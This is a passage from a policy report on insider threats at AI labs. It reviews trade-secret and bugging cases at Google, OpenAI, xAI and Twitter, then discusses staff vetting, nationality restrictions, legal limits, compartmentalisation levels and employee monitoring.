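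Ding was building a second career in China at the same time. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to The Wire China, Ding claimed in a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people worldwide who could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips. Zhisuan stated in a document that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his badge several times to make him appear to be at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

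He fits the pattern of CERT's ambitious leader better than the critical path. Published accounts describe ambition and an opportunity, with little sign of a grievance against Google. The copying also seems to have begun before Rongshu offered him a job, which suggests he started on his own initiative.

According to the indictment, Google first questioned Ding in early December 2023, after it noticed a new upload and more than 18 months after his first one. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. The Justice Department says he then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors at a public event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. That led it to search his earlier network activity, and it found the main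 theft.

The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, initially on four counts of trade secret theft (Fortune, 2024). In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

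In August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld all seven for theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and a Chinese company does not count as the Chinese government, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, and the judge found too little evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind when he copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went undetected for a year and a half.

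On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. The prison term exceeded the guideline range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect the seriousness of the crime. American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, which is hard to calculate when the owner still has the original files.

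Other engineers have received longer sentences for stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a California company that developed missile-detection technology, got 46 months. The prospect of a year in prison may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company with the stolen material.

Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require the proof that a criminal conviction does, so they do not change the judge's finding on espionage.

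### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet heard the case against him. A Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, he joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, the company's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

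Prosecutors say Alfozan installed the device two days earlier and encrypted its memory card. They say he used his wife's account on an AI chatbot to research how to build it, and asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars. He was not authorized to use the conference room, yet cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it almost a dozen times in September. The room had no camera when the device was installed. OpenAI then added one, which recorded him looking behind the television, according to the complaint described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Staff also opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identification.

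The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his family on one-way tickets. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not allege espionage or explain what he meant to do with the recordings.

The government went further in later filings, then partly backed down. In October, prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom, and that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets on which his wife and baby left after the arrest. Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) reported these claims, but its headline suggests more than they prove. Someone planning to take a job at home would also have Saudi contacts and one-way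 tickets, and Alfozan had spoken openly of returning to work there one day. His lawyer denies any foreign involvement.

In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 23 November they filed new allegations. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, prosecutors described more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, covering dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say that he was in contact with Saudi Arabia's communications minister in August and September, and that he photographed the terms of a confidential deal. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee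 who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, adds an allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox.

The next day Judge Alex Tse granted bail on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer may have such material without stealing it. The defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

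If the November allegations are true, he went undetected for more than two days. A recorder installed on 28 September and removed on the 30th could have captured at most 72 hours, so more than half of the 160 hours must have come from earlier recordings or other devices. In that case, the recording would have gone on for about three weeks before a routine check found the device. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention conversations, which the recorder could capture.

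### Employees who leave for a rival

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files three days before he resigned. xAI says it found the copying 17 days afterwards in a routine review of security logs, and that he admitted taking files in a signed statement. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible damage while a case continues, and does not establish that the claims are true.

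xAI also sued OpenAI itself, claiming that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI. An employee may take files to a new job without the new employer asking for them or using them, so a claim against the employer needs separate evidence.

Apple and OpenAI are in a similar dispute over poached employees. In such cases a court has to distinguish confidential files from the skill and general knowledge that employees may lawfully take with them. This is difficult in AI research, where a valuable insight may be short enough to remember.

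An older case at Google shows how much discovery can depend on luck. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on its self-driving cars, downloaded files in December 2015, left the next month and founded a company that Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo became suspicious about a year later, when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison and had to pay $756,499.22 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

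### Saudi Arabia's agent at Twitter

The case of Ahmad Abouammo shows what kind of evidence can prove that an insider worked for a foreign government. He managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa and could look up private details of users' accounts. In December 2014, an official close to the Saudi crown prince gave him a luxury watch in London. Abouammo then looked up information about an anonymous critic of the Saudi government, and the official paid him about $300,000 through a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

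A second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, allegedly viewed data from more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. The FBI warned Twitter about him late that year. Twitter questioned him and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. US prosecutors have charged him, but he has never stood trial. A company that confronts a suspect before agreeing on a plan with investigators may lose the chance of an arrest. OpenAI, by contrast, watched the room with a new camera and involved the FBI before Alfozan's planned flight.

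The FBI arrested Abouammo in 2019, and in August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, money laundering and falsifying records, among other charges. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing, and the Supreme Court later agreed to hear his challenge to the conviction for falsifying records.

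Prosecutors could show a gift, payments and searches that matched what the Saudi official wanted. They had no comparable evidence that Ding worked for the Chinese state. They have not charged Alfozan with acting for Saudi Arabia, though the contacts they describe in his case might one day support that charge.

### Comparing the cases

| Person and company | Access | Route | What led to discovery | Time until discovery | Legal position |
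|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer on AI infrastructure | Uploaded files to a personal account (proved) | A late upload, then news of his talk to investors | About 18 months | Seven theft convictions, under appeal; espionage convictions overturned |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer with a staff badge | Hid a recorder in a meeting room (alleged) | Routine check of the room | Two days for the device, about three weeks for the alleged recordings | Pleaded not guilty; on bail |
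| Former engineer, xAI | Engineer on AI models | Copied files before resigning (alleged) | Review of security logs | 17 days | Civil lawsuit |
| Levandowski, Google | Senior engineer on self-driving cars | Downloaded files before leaving (admitted for one count) | A supplier's misdirected email | About a year | 18 months in prison; pardoned |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Manager with access to user data | Looked up a Saudi critic's data for payment (proved) | FBI investigation | About a year before the FBI warned Twitter about his colleague | Convicted; new sentencing ordered |

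In three of the five cases, crucial information came from outside the company, through an investor event, a supplier's mistake and the FBI. The two faster discoveries came from checks the companies were already making. Five cases are too few to estimate how well such checks work, but they suggest that routine checks can save months.

All five people left physical or digital evidence. An employee who memorises a training method and explains it to a rival leaves neither, so the same investigations would probably find nothing. The known cases therefore give a distorted picture of the typical insider. Suppose 100 thieves copy large numbers of files and 50 are caught, while another 100 memorise information and pass it on in conversation, and 5 are caught. File copiers would then make up 91 per cent of the known cases (50 of 55) but only half of the thieves.

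None of the five appears to have taken the job in order to steal. Such placed insiders may be rare at technology companies, or they may be good at avoiding discovery, and the known cases don't show which. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than is typical, because the table leaves out thieves who are still undetected. A lab can learn something about its own blind spots by asking a trusted employee to act as a malicious insider in an authorised exercise, because it then knows exactly what there was to find.

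## Vetting staff and the dispute over nationality

Vetting means checking whether people are who they claim to be and whether an employer can reasonably trust them with sensitive work. Many companies do it only once, before hiring, but US government agencies do it repeatedly. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, lists five occasions: when someone joins, continuously while they work, when they move to a more sensitive role, when they transfer between agencies, and when they return after time away.

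### Checks before hiring

In an identity check, the employer confirms first that the name and documents belong to a real person, and then that the applicant is that person. A stolen identity passes the first step because its owner exists and may have a clean record. The second step requires someone to compare the applicant's face with an official photograph, preferably in person.

Impostors can give accomplices' telephone numbers as references, so a recruiter should look up the number of the former employer or university independently. AI researchers are easier to check than most applicants because they publish. An interviewer can ask the applicant what went wrong during the work behind a paper, or ask a co-author whether the applicant took part.

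Financial checks look for serious debts and for income the applicant cannot explain. Debt can make someone easier to bribe, but student loans and mortgages are common, so missed payments and hidden debts are more informative than the total owed. Questions about foreign ties cover close relatives, property, business interests and government funding abroad. A tie that the applicant discloses will rarely need to disqualify them. Hiding one is more worrying, because a foreign intelligence service that knows about the tie can threaten to expose the lie.

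A lab may want new staff to start before their checks are complete. US agencies can allow this after the first record checks, and Thiergart and colleagues also permit provisional access if the lab adds other controls. For example, a new researcher could work with published models for the first few weeks.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2024 that the workers brought in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced cases in which such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. Investigators had searched 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. At a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps employers' laptops running so that workers abroad can control them and appear to be in the United States.

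Christina Chapman ran one from her home in Arizona. According to the Justice Department, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code to personal accounts. In one of the cases announced that June, someone overseas accessed files belonging to a Californian company that develops AI-powered defence equipment.

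KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, described in July 2024 how it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. It held four video interviews and ran a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The applicant had altered a stock photograph with AI to match. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only after the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

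A lab can defeat this version of the scheme by meeting every new employee in person, checking their documents and handing over the laptop at the same meeting. A laptop delivery address that differs from the one on the application should at least prompt a call. These measures don't work if the accomplice is willing to appear in person. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen in Maryland, used his own identity to get jobs at 13 companies and let someone in China do much of the work. The lab also needs to confirm, after hiring, that the person doing the work is the person it hired, which is much easier with regular meetings in the office.

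### Rescreening and changes of role

After joining a lab, staff may run into debt, start a company or come under pressure from a foreign government. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening staff with the least sensitive access every 18 months and those with the most sensitive access every 13 months. If one of these changes happens at a random time, the next screening will come an average of nine months later for the first group and six and a half months later for the second.

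Either schedule would have required at least one screening between Linwei Ding's first upload from Google in May 2022 and Google's first questions to him in December 2023. He might have lied about his job talks and his own company in China, but a search of company records could have exposed the lie about the company. Rescreening is less likely to catch an employee who acts alone and has no outside business.

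A promotion or transfer calls for a new review because the lab may have hired the person for a much less sensitive job. Someone hired to improve the company's website might move to the model training team two years later. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen anyone whose new role has a higher sensitivity level, and would review every position's level once a year. The annual review matters because a job can become more sensitive while its title stays the same.

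### The SL5 Standard's staff levels

The draft *SL5 Standard* assigns every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights. The levels apply to individual jobs, so a company aiming for SL5, the highest level of defence, would still have many employees at SenL-1.

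| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus verified interviews with the employee and referees | Also give notice of travel and accept that some operations need two people's approval |
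| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. It goes to everyone, including staff at SenL-1, which is a lot to ask of a receptionist or a designer. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they must enter in pairs.

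Private vetting is the only kind the draft specifies. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as the closest companies can feasibly get to a government clearance. They suggest that if it proves insufficient, companies might seek government involvement through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation. Their rule that two people must approve critical operations partly makes up for the weakness of private checks, because a spy who passes the vetting would still need a second person's approval.

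*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews and a workshop with industry and government experts, also calls for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. The experts did not include such vetting in their list of the ten most important priorities, where sharing information about threats ranks second.

### Why a lab cannot order security clearances

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect government-style clearances at ISL5, their highest level for protecting research insights. They note that labs may be unable to reach it without government help, and advise any lab that might need ISL5 to start planning its personnel programme years ahead.

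*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how an American security clearance works. An agency or a cleared contractor first sponsors the applicant, who fills in a questionnaire and may give fingerprints. The agency runs initial database checks and can grant an interim clearance. An investigator then verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them. A trained official weighs the results against national guidelines. Those who pass enter continuous vetting, with automated checks on matters such as foreign travel, criminal activity and suspicious finances, and complete a new questionnaire every five years.

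The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, are based on how much damage a disclosure could do to national security. Even a cleared person may see classified information only if they need it for their duties.

This last condition is the main obstacle for a private lab. Its weights and training methods may be worth billions, but they are company property and generally not classified. A researcher who works only with them needs no access to classified information, so no agency has a reason to sponsor a clearance. A lab can obtain clearances by taking on classified government work, but only for employees whose duties involve that work.

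Citizenship is another obstacle. Under a Department of Defense directive on clearances for private industry, citizens can hold a security clearance, but immigrants can hold only a "limited access authorization". A lab that required full clearances for its most sensitive research would have to exclude non-citizens from that work, whatever their personal records.

The government could also help without granting clearances. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies and mentions help with vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that officials could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and give the lab only a recommendation on access. That would protect intelligence sources, but the lab and the employee would have few ways to challenge a mistake.

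### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

About a week after that memorandum, the US government briefly made lab employees' nationality a legal problem. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He relied on the deemed export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

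Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too. On 26 June Lutnick exempted those employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The government lifted the restrictions on both models four days later.

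Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export-control specialists doubted that he had the authority to issue the order, because the rules do not cover remote access to software. No court settled the question before he withdrew the order, and the government could try the same approach with another lab.

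The order covered many employees whom nobody suspected of anything, and it would have been a poor defence against insiders. American export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order would not have covered someone with the immigration status of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room.

### Jacob Coxon's claim

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that China already had spies inside both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said 90 per cent. He offered no evidence, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*.

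According to the news site Infobae, Coxon named no suspects, rejected stereotyping of Chinese people and said he did not want a witch hunt. He said colleagues discussed the subject at work, sometimes as a joke. He expected a ban on Chinese citizens in the labs, which he called a little sad because they were his friends. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* adds that he wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry.

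Coxon's figure is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of secretly working for China. The chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.9995^5000), although any particular employee is almost certainly innocent. Coxon could therefore be right about the labs without his claim being a reason to distrust any particular Chinese colleague. But the 1 in 2,000 rate is made up for this example, and he provided nothing from which to estimate the real one.

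Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares this suspicion. In March 2025 he said he assumed that spies had already obtained some sensitive information from American AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He did not publish evidence either, and he was asking the government for help at the time.

Coxon also said the labs do no background checks on employees. That looks wrong at least for OpenAI, whose job advertisements have told applicants to expect a check. His broader complaint, that the checks fall far short of those for work on weapons, is more plausible. He admitted he was no expert on security procedures and did not say which ones the labs should adopt.

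### The case for restricting foreign nationals

The main argument for restrictions is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad through their relatives at home. A lab cannot detect such pressure by examining an employee's character. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

Chinese intelligence has also targeted engineers with personal ties to China. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a Chinese university in 2017 and then pressed for technical information. The FBI intervened, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to meet the engineer. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. The case shows both that the threat is real and that cooperative employees are valuable, since the engineer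 helped investigators catch Xu.

### The case against

Opponents of restrictions point out how much the labs depend on foreign researchers. World Journal cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo that 38 per cent of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, compared with 37 per cent from the US. Just Security also gives 38 per cent, but as the share of people with a first degree from China among everyone who published at leading AI conferences. Some of those graduates have since become Americans, so a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship. Neither figure measures how many employees a ban would remove, although the number would clearly be large.

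A ban could also send secrets to China. A researcher who loses a job at an American lab keeps the methods they have learned, and Chinese companies would be eager to hire them. Something similar happened with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government took away his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism and kept him under restrictions for five years. He then left for China, where he led the development of its missiles.

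The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, and soon extended it to academics accused of hiding Chinese funding. MIT Technology Review examined the cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped several prominent cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. The department closed the programme in February 2022, saying it had contributed to a harmful perception of bias, though its review found no improper motive in the prosecutions.

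The low conviction share makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China. Prosecutors also won convictions, including Xu's. But the record suggests that investigators who start with a nationality will accuse many innocent people.

Insiders come from many countries, including the United States. Ahmad Abouammo, who passed Twitter users' data to a Saudi official, was an American citizen. So was Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow for nine years while holding a clearance. These cases show that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty, but they don't show that citizens and foreigners carry equal risks. The US government gives most of its secrets only to citizens, so most of the people who betray them will be citizens.

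Suppose a lab of 5,000 people employs 1,000 Chinese citizens and has three spies working for China, two of whom are Chinese citizens. A ban on employing Chinese citizens would remove those two spies along with 998 innocent employees, and the third spy would remain. China could replace the two by recruiting people of other nationalities. The ban might still be justified for a team of ten with direct access to the weights, where the lab could find replacements and one spy could do enormous harm. If the ban covered the whole company, the lab would lose far more innocent employees for each spy removed.

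### Screening contacts and conduct

Just Security proposes a middle course that defence companies already use. American arms-export rules allow some companies to give foreign employees access to controlled information after checking them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. A lab would check most staff briefly, look more closely at those who test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, and reserve the most rigorous review for the few who could copy weights or disable a model's safeguards.

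This treats individuals more fairly than a ban, but Chinese employees would still face more scrutiny than others. If 800 of the lab's 1,000 Chinese citizens regularly visited family in China, and 200 of its other 4,000 employees had similar contacts there, Chinese citizens would make up 80 per cent of those flagged, even though the lab had never asked about nationality. Visiting one's parents is also very weak evidence of spying. The review is more useful if it concentrates on unexplained payments, undisclosed jobs and contacts the employee has tried to hide.

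Some legal restrictions would remain regardless of what the review found. Just Security explains that American policy is to deny arms-export licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to keep them out of tests designed to draw weapons-related information from a model.

### Legal limits in the United States

American law restricts a lab's freedom to screen staff by nationality on its own initiative. The Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. People on temporary work visas lack this second protection. Both laws make exceptions for security requirements imposed by the government, but not for a company's own policy.

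The aerospace model that Coxon favours led to a lawsuit in August 2023, when the Justice Department accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had claimed that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no court decided whether the policy was lawful.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants to take a polygraph, or lie detector test. A lab investigating a specific loss, including one from industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take one if the employee had access to what was lost and the lab has reasonable grounds to suspect them. The law also exempts some contractors of intelligence agencies.

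Labs lose little from the ban on polygraph tests for applicants. The US National Research Council calculated in 2003 that a polygraph accurate enough to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying.

Background checks are lawful under certain conditions. If an outside firm investigates an applicant in California, the employer must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive AI jobs. But the right to a copy protects applicants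 from mistakes, which are a particular risk when investigators match common Chinese names across databases.

California also bars most employers from using credit reports in hiring but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. Many research jobs at an AI lab would probably qualify, while a job in the canteen would not.

### Legal limits in the UK and the EU

In Britain the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a blanket ban on Chinese applicants would normally be unlawful. The Act allows proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but a lab that relied on this would have to show why less drastic checks were not enough. Most private employers can obtain only a basic criminal record check, which leaves out old convictions the law treats as spent. Security clearances need a sponsor, as they do in the United States. No general law bans polygraphs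 at work, but an employer would have to justify the test under data protection law, which is difficult because polygraphs produce so many false results.

EU law forbids employers to discriminate between citizens of member states by nationality. The EU's racial equality directive prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin, but it does not cover treating non-EU citizens differently because of their nationality, though national laws may protect them. The General Data Protection Regulation allows employers to process criminal records only under official control or where a specific law permits it. An applicant's consent is rarely enough, because people who need the job cannot easily refuse. Rules on polygraphs vary by country, but the EU's AI Act bans most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, which would rule out many automated lie detectors in job interviews.

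A lab with offices in several countries may therefore be unable to use one vetting procedure everywhere. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to make checks on foreign citizens and overseas staff equivalent to those in the US. Until a lab solves this, it can limit each office's access according to the checks it can carry out there. Otherwise a spy could apply to the office with the weakest checks and gain the same access as a researcher at headquarters.

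## Compartments, monitoring and the protection of dissent

Vetting before hiring will miss some people who pose a risk, and others become a risk after joining, so a lab also has to limit how much one trusted employee can take. It can divide its secrets into compartments, require two people for the most sensitive operations, and watch for unusual behaviour. These measures can also slow research and discourage employees from warning others about dangers at work. That conflict became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

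### Compartments from ISL2 to ISL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each lab choose the boundaries of its compartments. A lab might separate new model designs from methods for preparing training data, or general improvements from those that matter mainly for dangerous capabilities.

They illustrate the levels with an imaginary lab whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who helps choose the lab's training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. In a lab without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. At ISL1 the lab encrypts and logs its communications, but anyone with a company login can still open the recipe, so an attacker needs to steal only one account.

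At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. When Chen's manager asks, the training team's leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe. This adds almost no burden, but it depends on a busy person's judgement, and no software would stop the leader from sending everything.

ISL3 makes the arrangement formal. Each compartment has a documented purpose, a list of authorised people, its own non-disclosure agreement and a codeword that gives no hint of the contents. The login system enforces the list, and monitoring software records information that moves between compartments. (An overview in the RAND report places authorisation lists at ISL2, but the detailed description introduces them at ISL3.) Chen now receives a summary from which an authorised researcher has removed the recipe's techniques. The software flags the transfer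 because it is the first between the two compartments. An insider who asked for material from many compartments would leave a trail of requests.

At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server in Chen's compartment can't read the training team's files. The operating system tags any document derived from a secret and prevents anyone from copying it to an unapproved place. Two members of the training team must approve Chen's summary, and her copy carries a marker that identifies it as hers.

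ISL5 adds physical separation. Staff in the most sensitive compartments each work in only one, and may have a cooling-off period before moving to another. Chen doesn't know who works on training. Her request goes through administrators who can see that it exists but not its technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

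Suppose a lab has eight secrets and 400 researchers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If everyone knows everything, the lab has a 33 per cent chance of losing all eight secrets that year. If it divides the researchers into eight compartments of 50, each with one secret, the chance of losing any particular secret falls to about 5 per cent. The chance of losing at least one is still 33 per cent, because there are as many potential leakers as before, but each of them can leak only one secret.

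Some people have to work across compartment boundaries, including senior executives and the staff who run shared systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that completely isolating insights may be impossible, and they expect the ISL5 ban on shared staff to be particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Safety researchers have a similar difficulty. To judge whether a model is dangerous, they may need its design, training data and test results, which the lab may keep in three separate compartments. A small safety team with access to all three would solve this, but each member would be a more valuable target for a spy.

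### Two-person access, rotation and traceable copies

At ISL4, nobody can open the most sensitive insights alone. A lab can enforce this by splitting an encryption key among several custodians so that, for example, any two of five can unlock a file together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect labs to use such split keys for their most sensitive secrets from ISL3 upward. The rule works only if the second person understands each request, and a colleague who approves 50 a day will probably stop reading them. It also doesn't prevent two authorised people from remembering what they read.

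Some misuse continues only while the offender is there to hide it. So at ISL4, labs rotate highly privileged jobs and require the people in them to take holidays, during which a replacement may notice an unexplained account or a gap in the logs. American bank regulators have long recommended two consecutive weeks away for the same reason. But rotation weakens compartments, because if four people hold a post in two years, all four learn its secrets. A lab could therefore rotate the administrators who run its systems and rely on holidays to check on its researchers.

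To trace a leak, a lab can give each reader a slightly different copy of a document, a technique called a canary trap. Six details with two versions each produce 64 combinations, enough to give each of 40 readers a unique copy. If the document turns up at a rival company, the lab can tell whose copy it was from the combination. That person may still be innocent, because someone could have stolen the copy from them. The technique also fails if a leaker explains the idea aloud without repeating any of the altered details.

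Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest slightly altered training recipes as one form of the trap. An engineer who trusted a false setting might waste an expensive training run, so it would be safer to vary details that nobody will use in an experiment.

### When an employee leaves

Besides reviewing a departing employee's recent downloads, a lab needs a fixed exit procedure. From ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to include:

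- prompt removal of every login and all building access;
- return of company devices and storage media;
- confirmation that the employee has returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts;
- a reminder of continuing duties under confidentiality agreements.

The confirmation is weak protection by itself, as Linwei Ding's false statement to Google showed, so the lab should check it against the download records. Once someone resigns, the lab can also limit their access to what they need to hand over their work. If the lab dismisses someone, it should close their accounts during the meeting, before an angry employee can use them.

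The procedure cannot remove what the employee has learned. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a lab there cannot use one to keep a researcher away from a rival until the knowledge is out of date. British courts will enforce such agreements if they are reasonable.

### How behavioural monitoring works

Monitoring software looks for changes in how people use their access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce it at ISL3, with inputs that include logins, file access and administrative actions. At ISL4 they add records of building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, the content of communications, and who contacted whom. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024), an order that covers the department's nuclear weapons sites among others, also requires information from human resources and counterintelligence staff.

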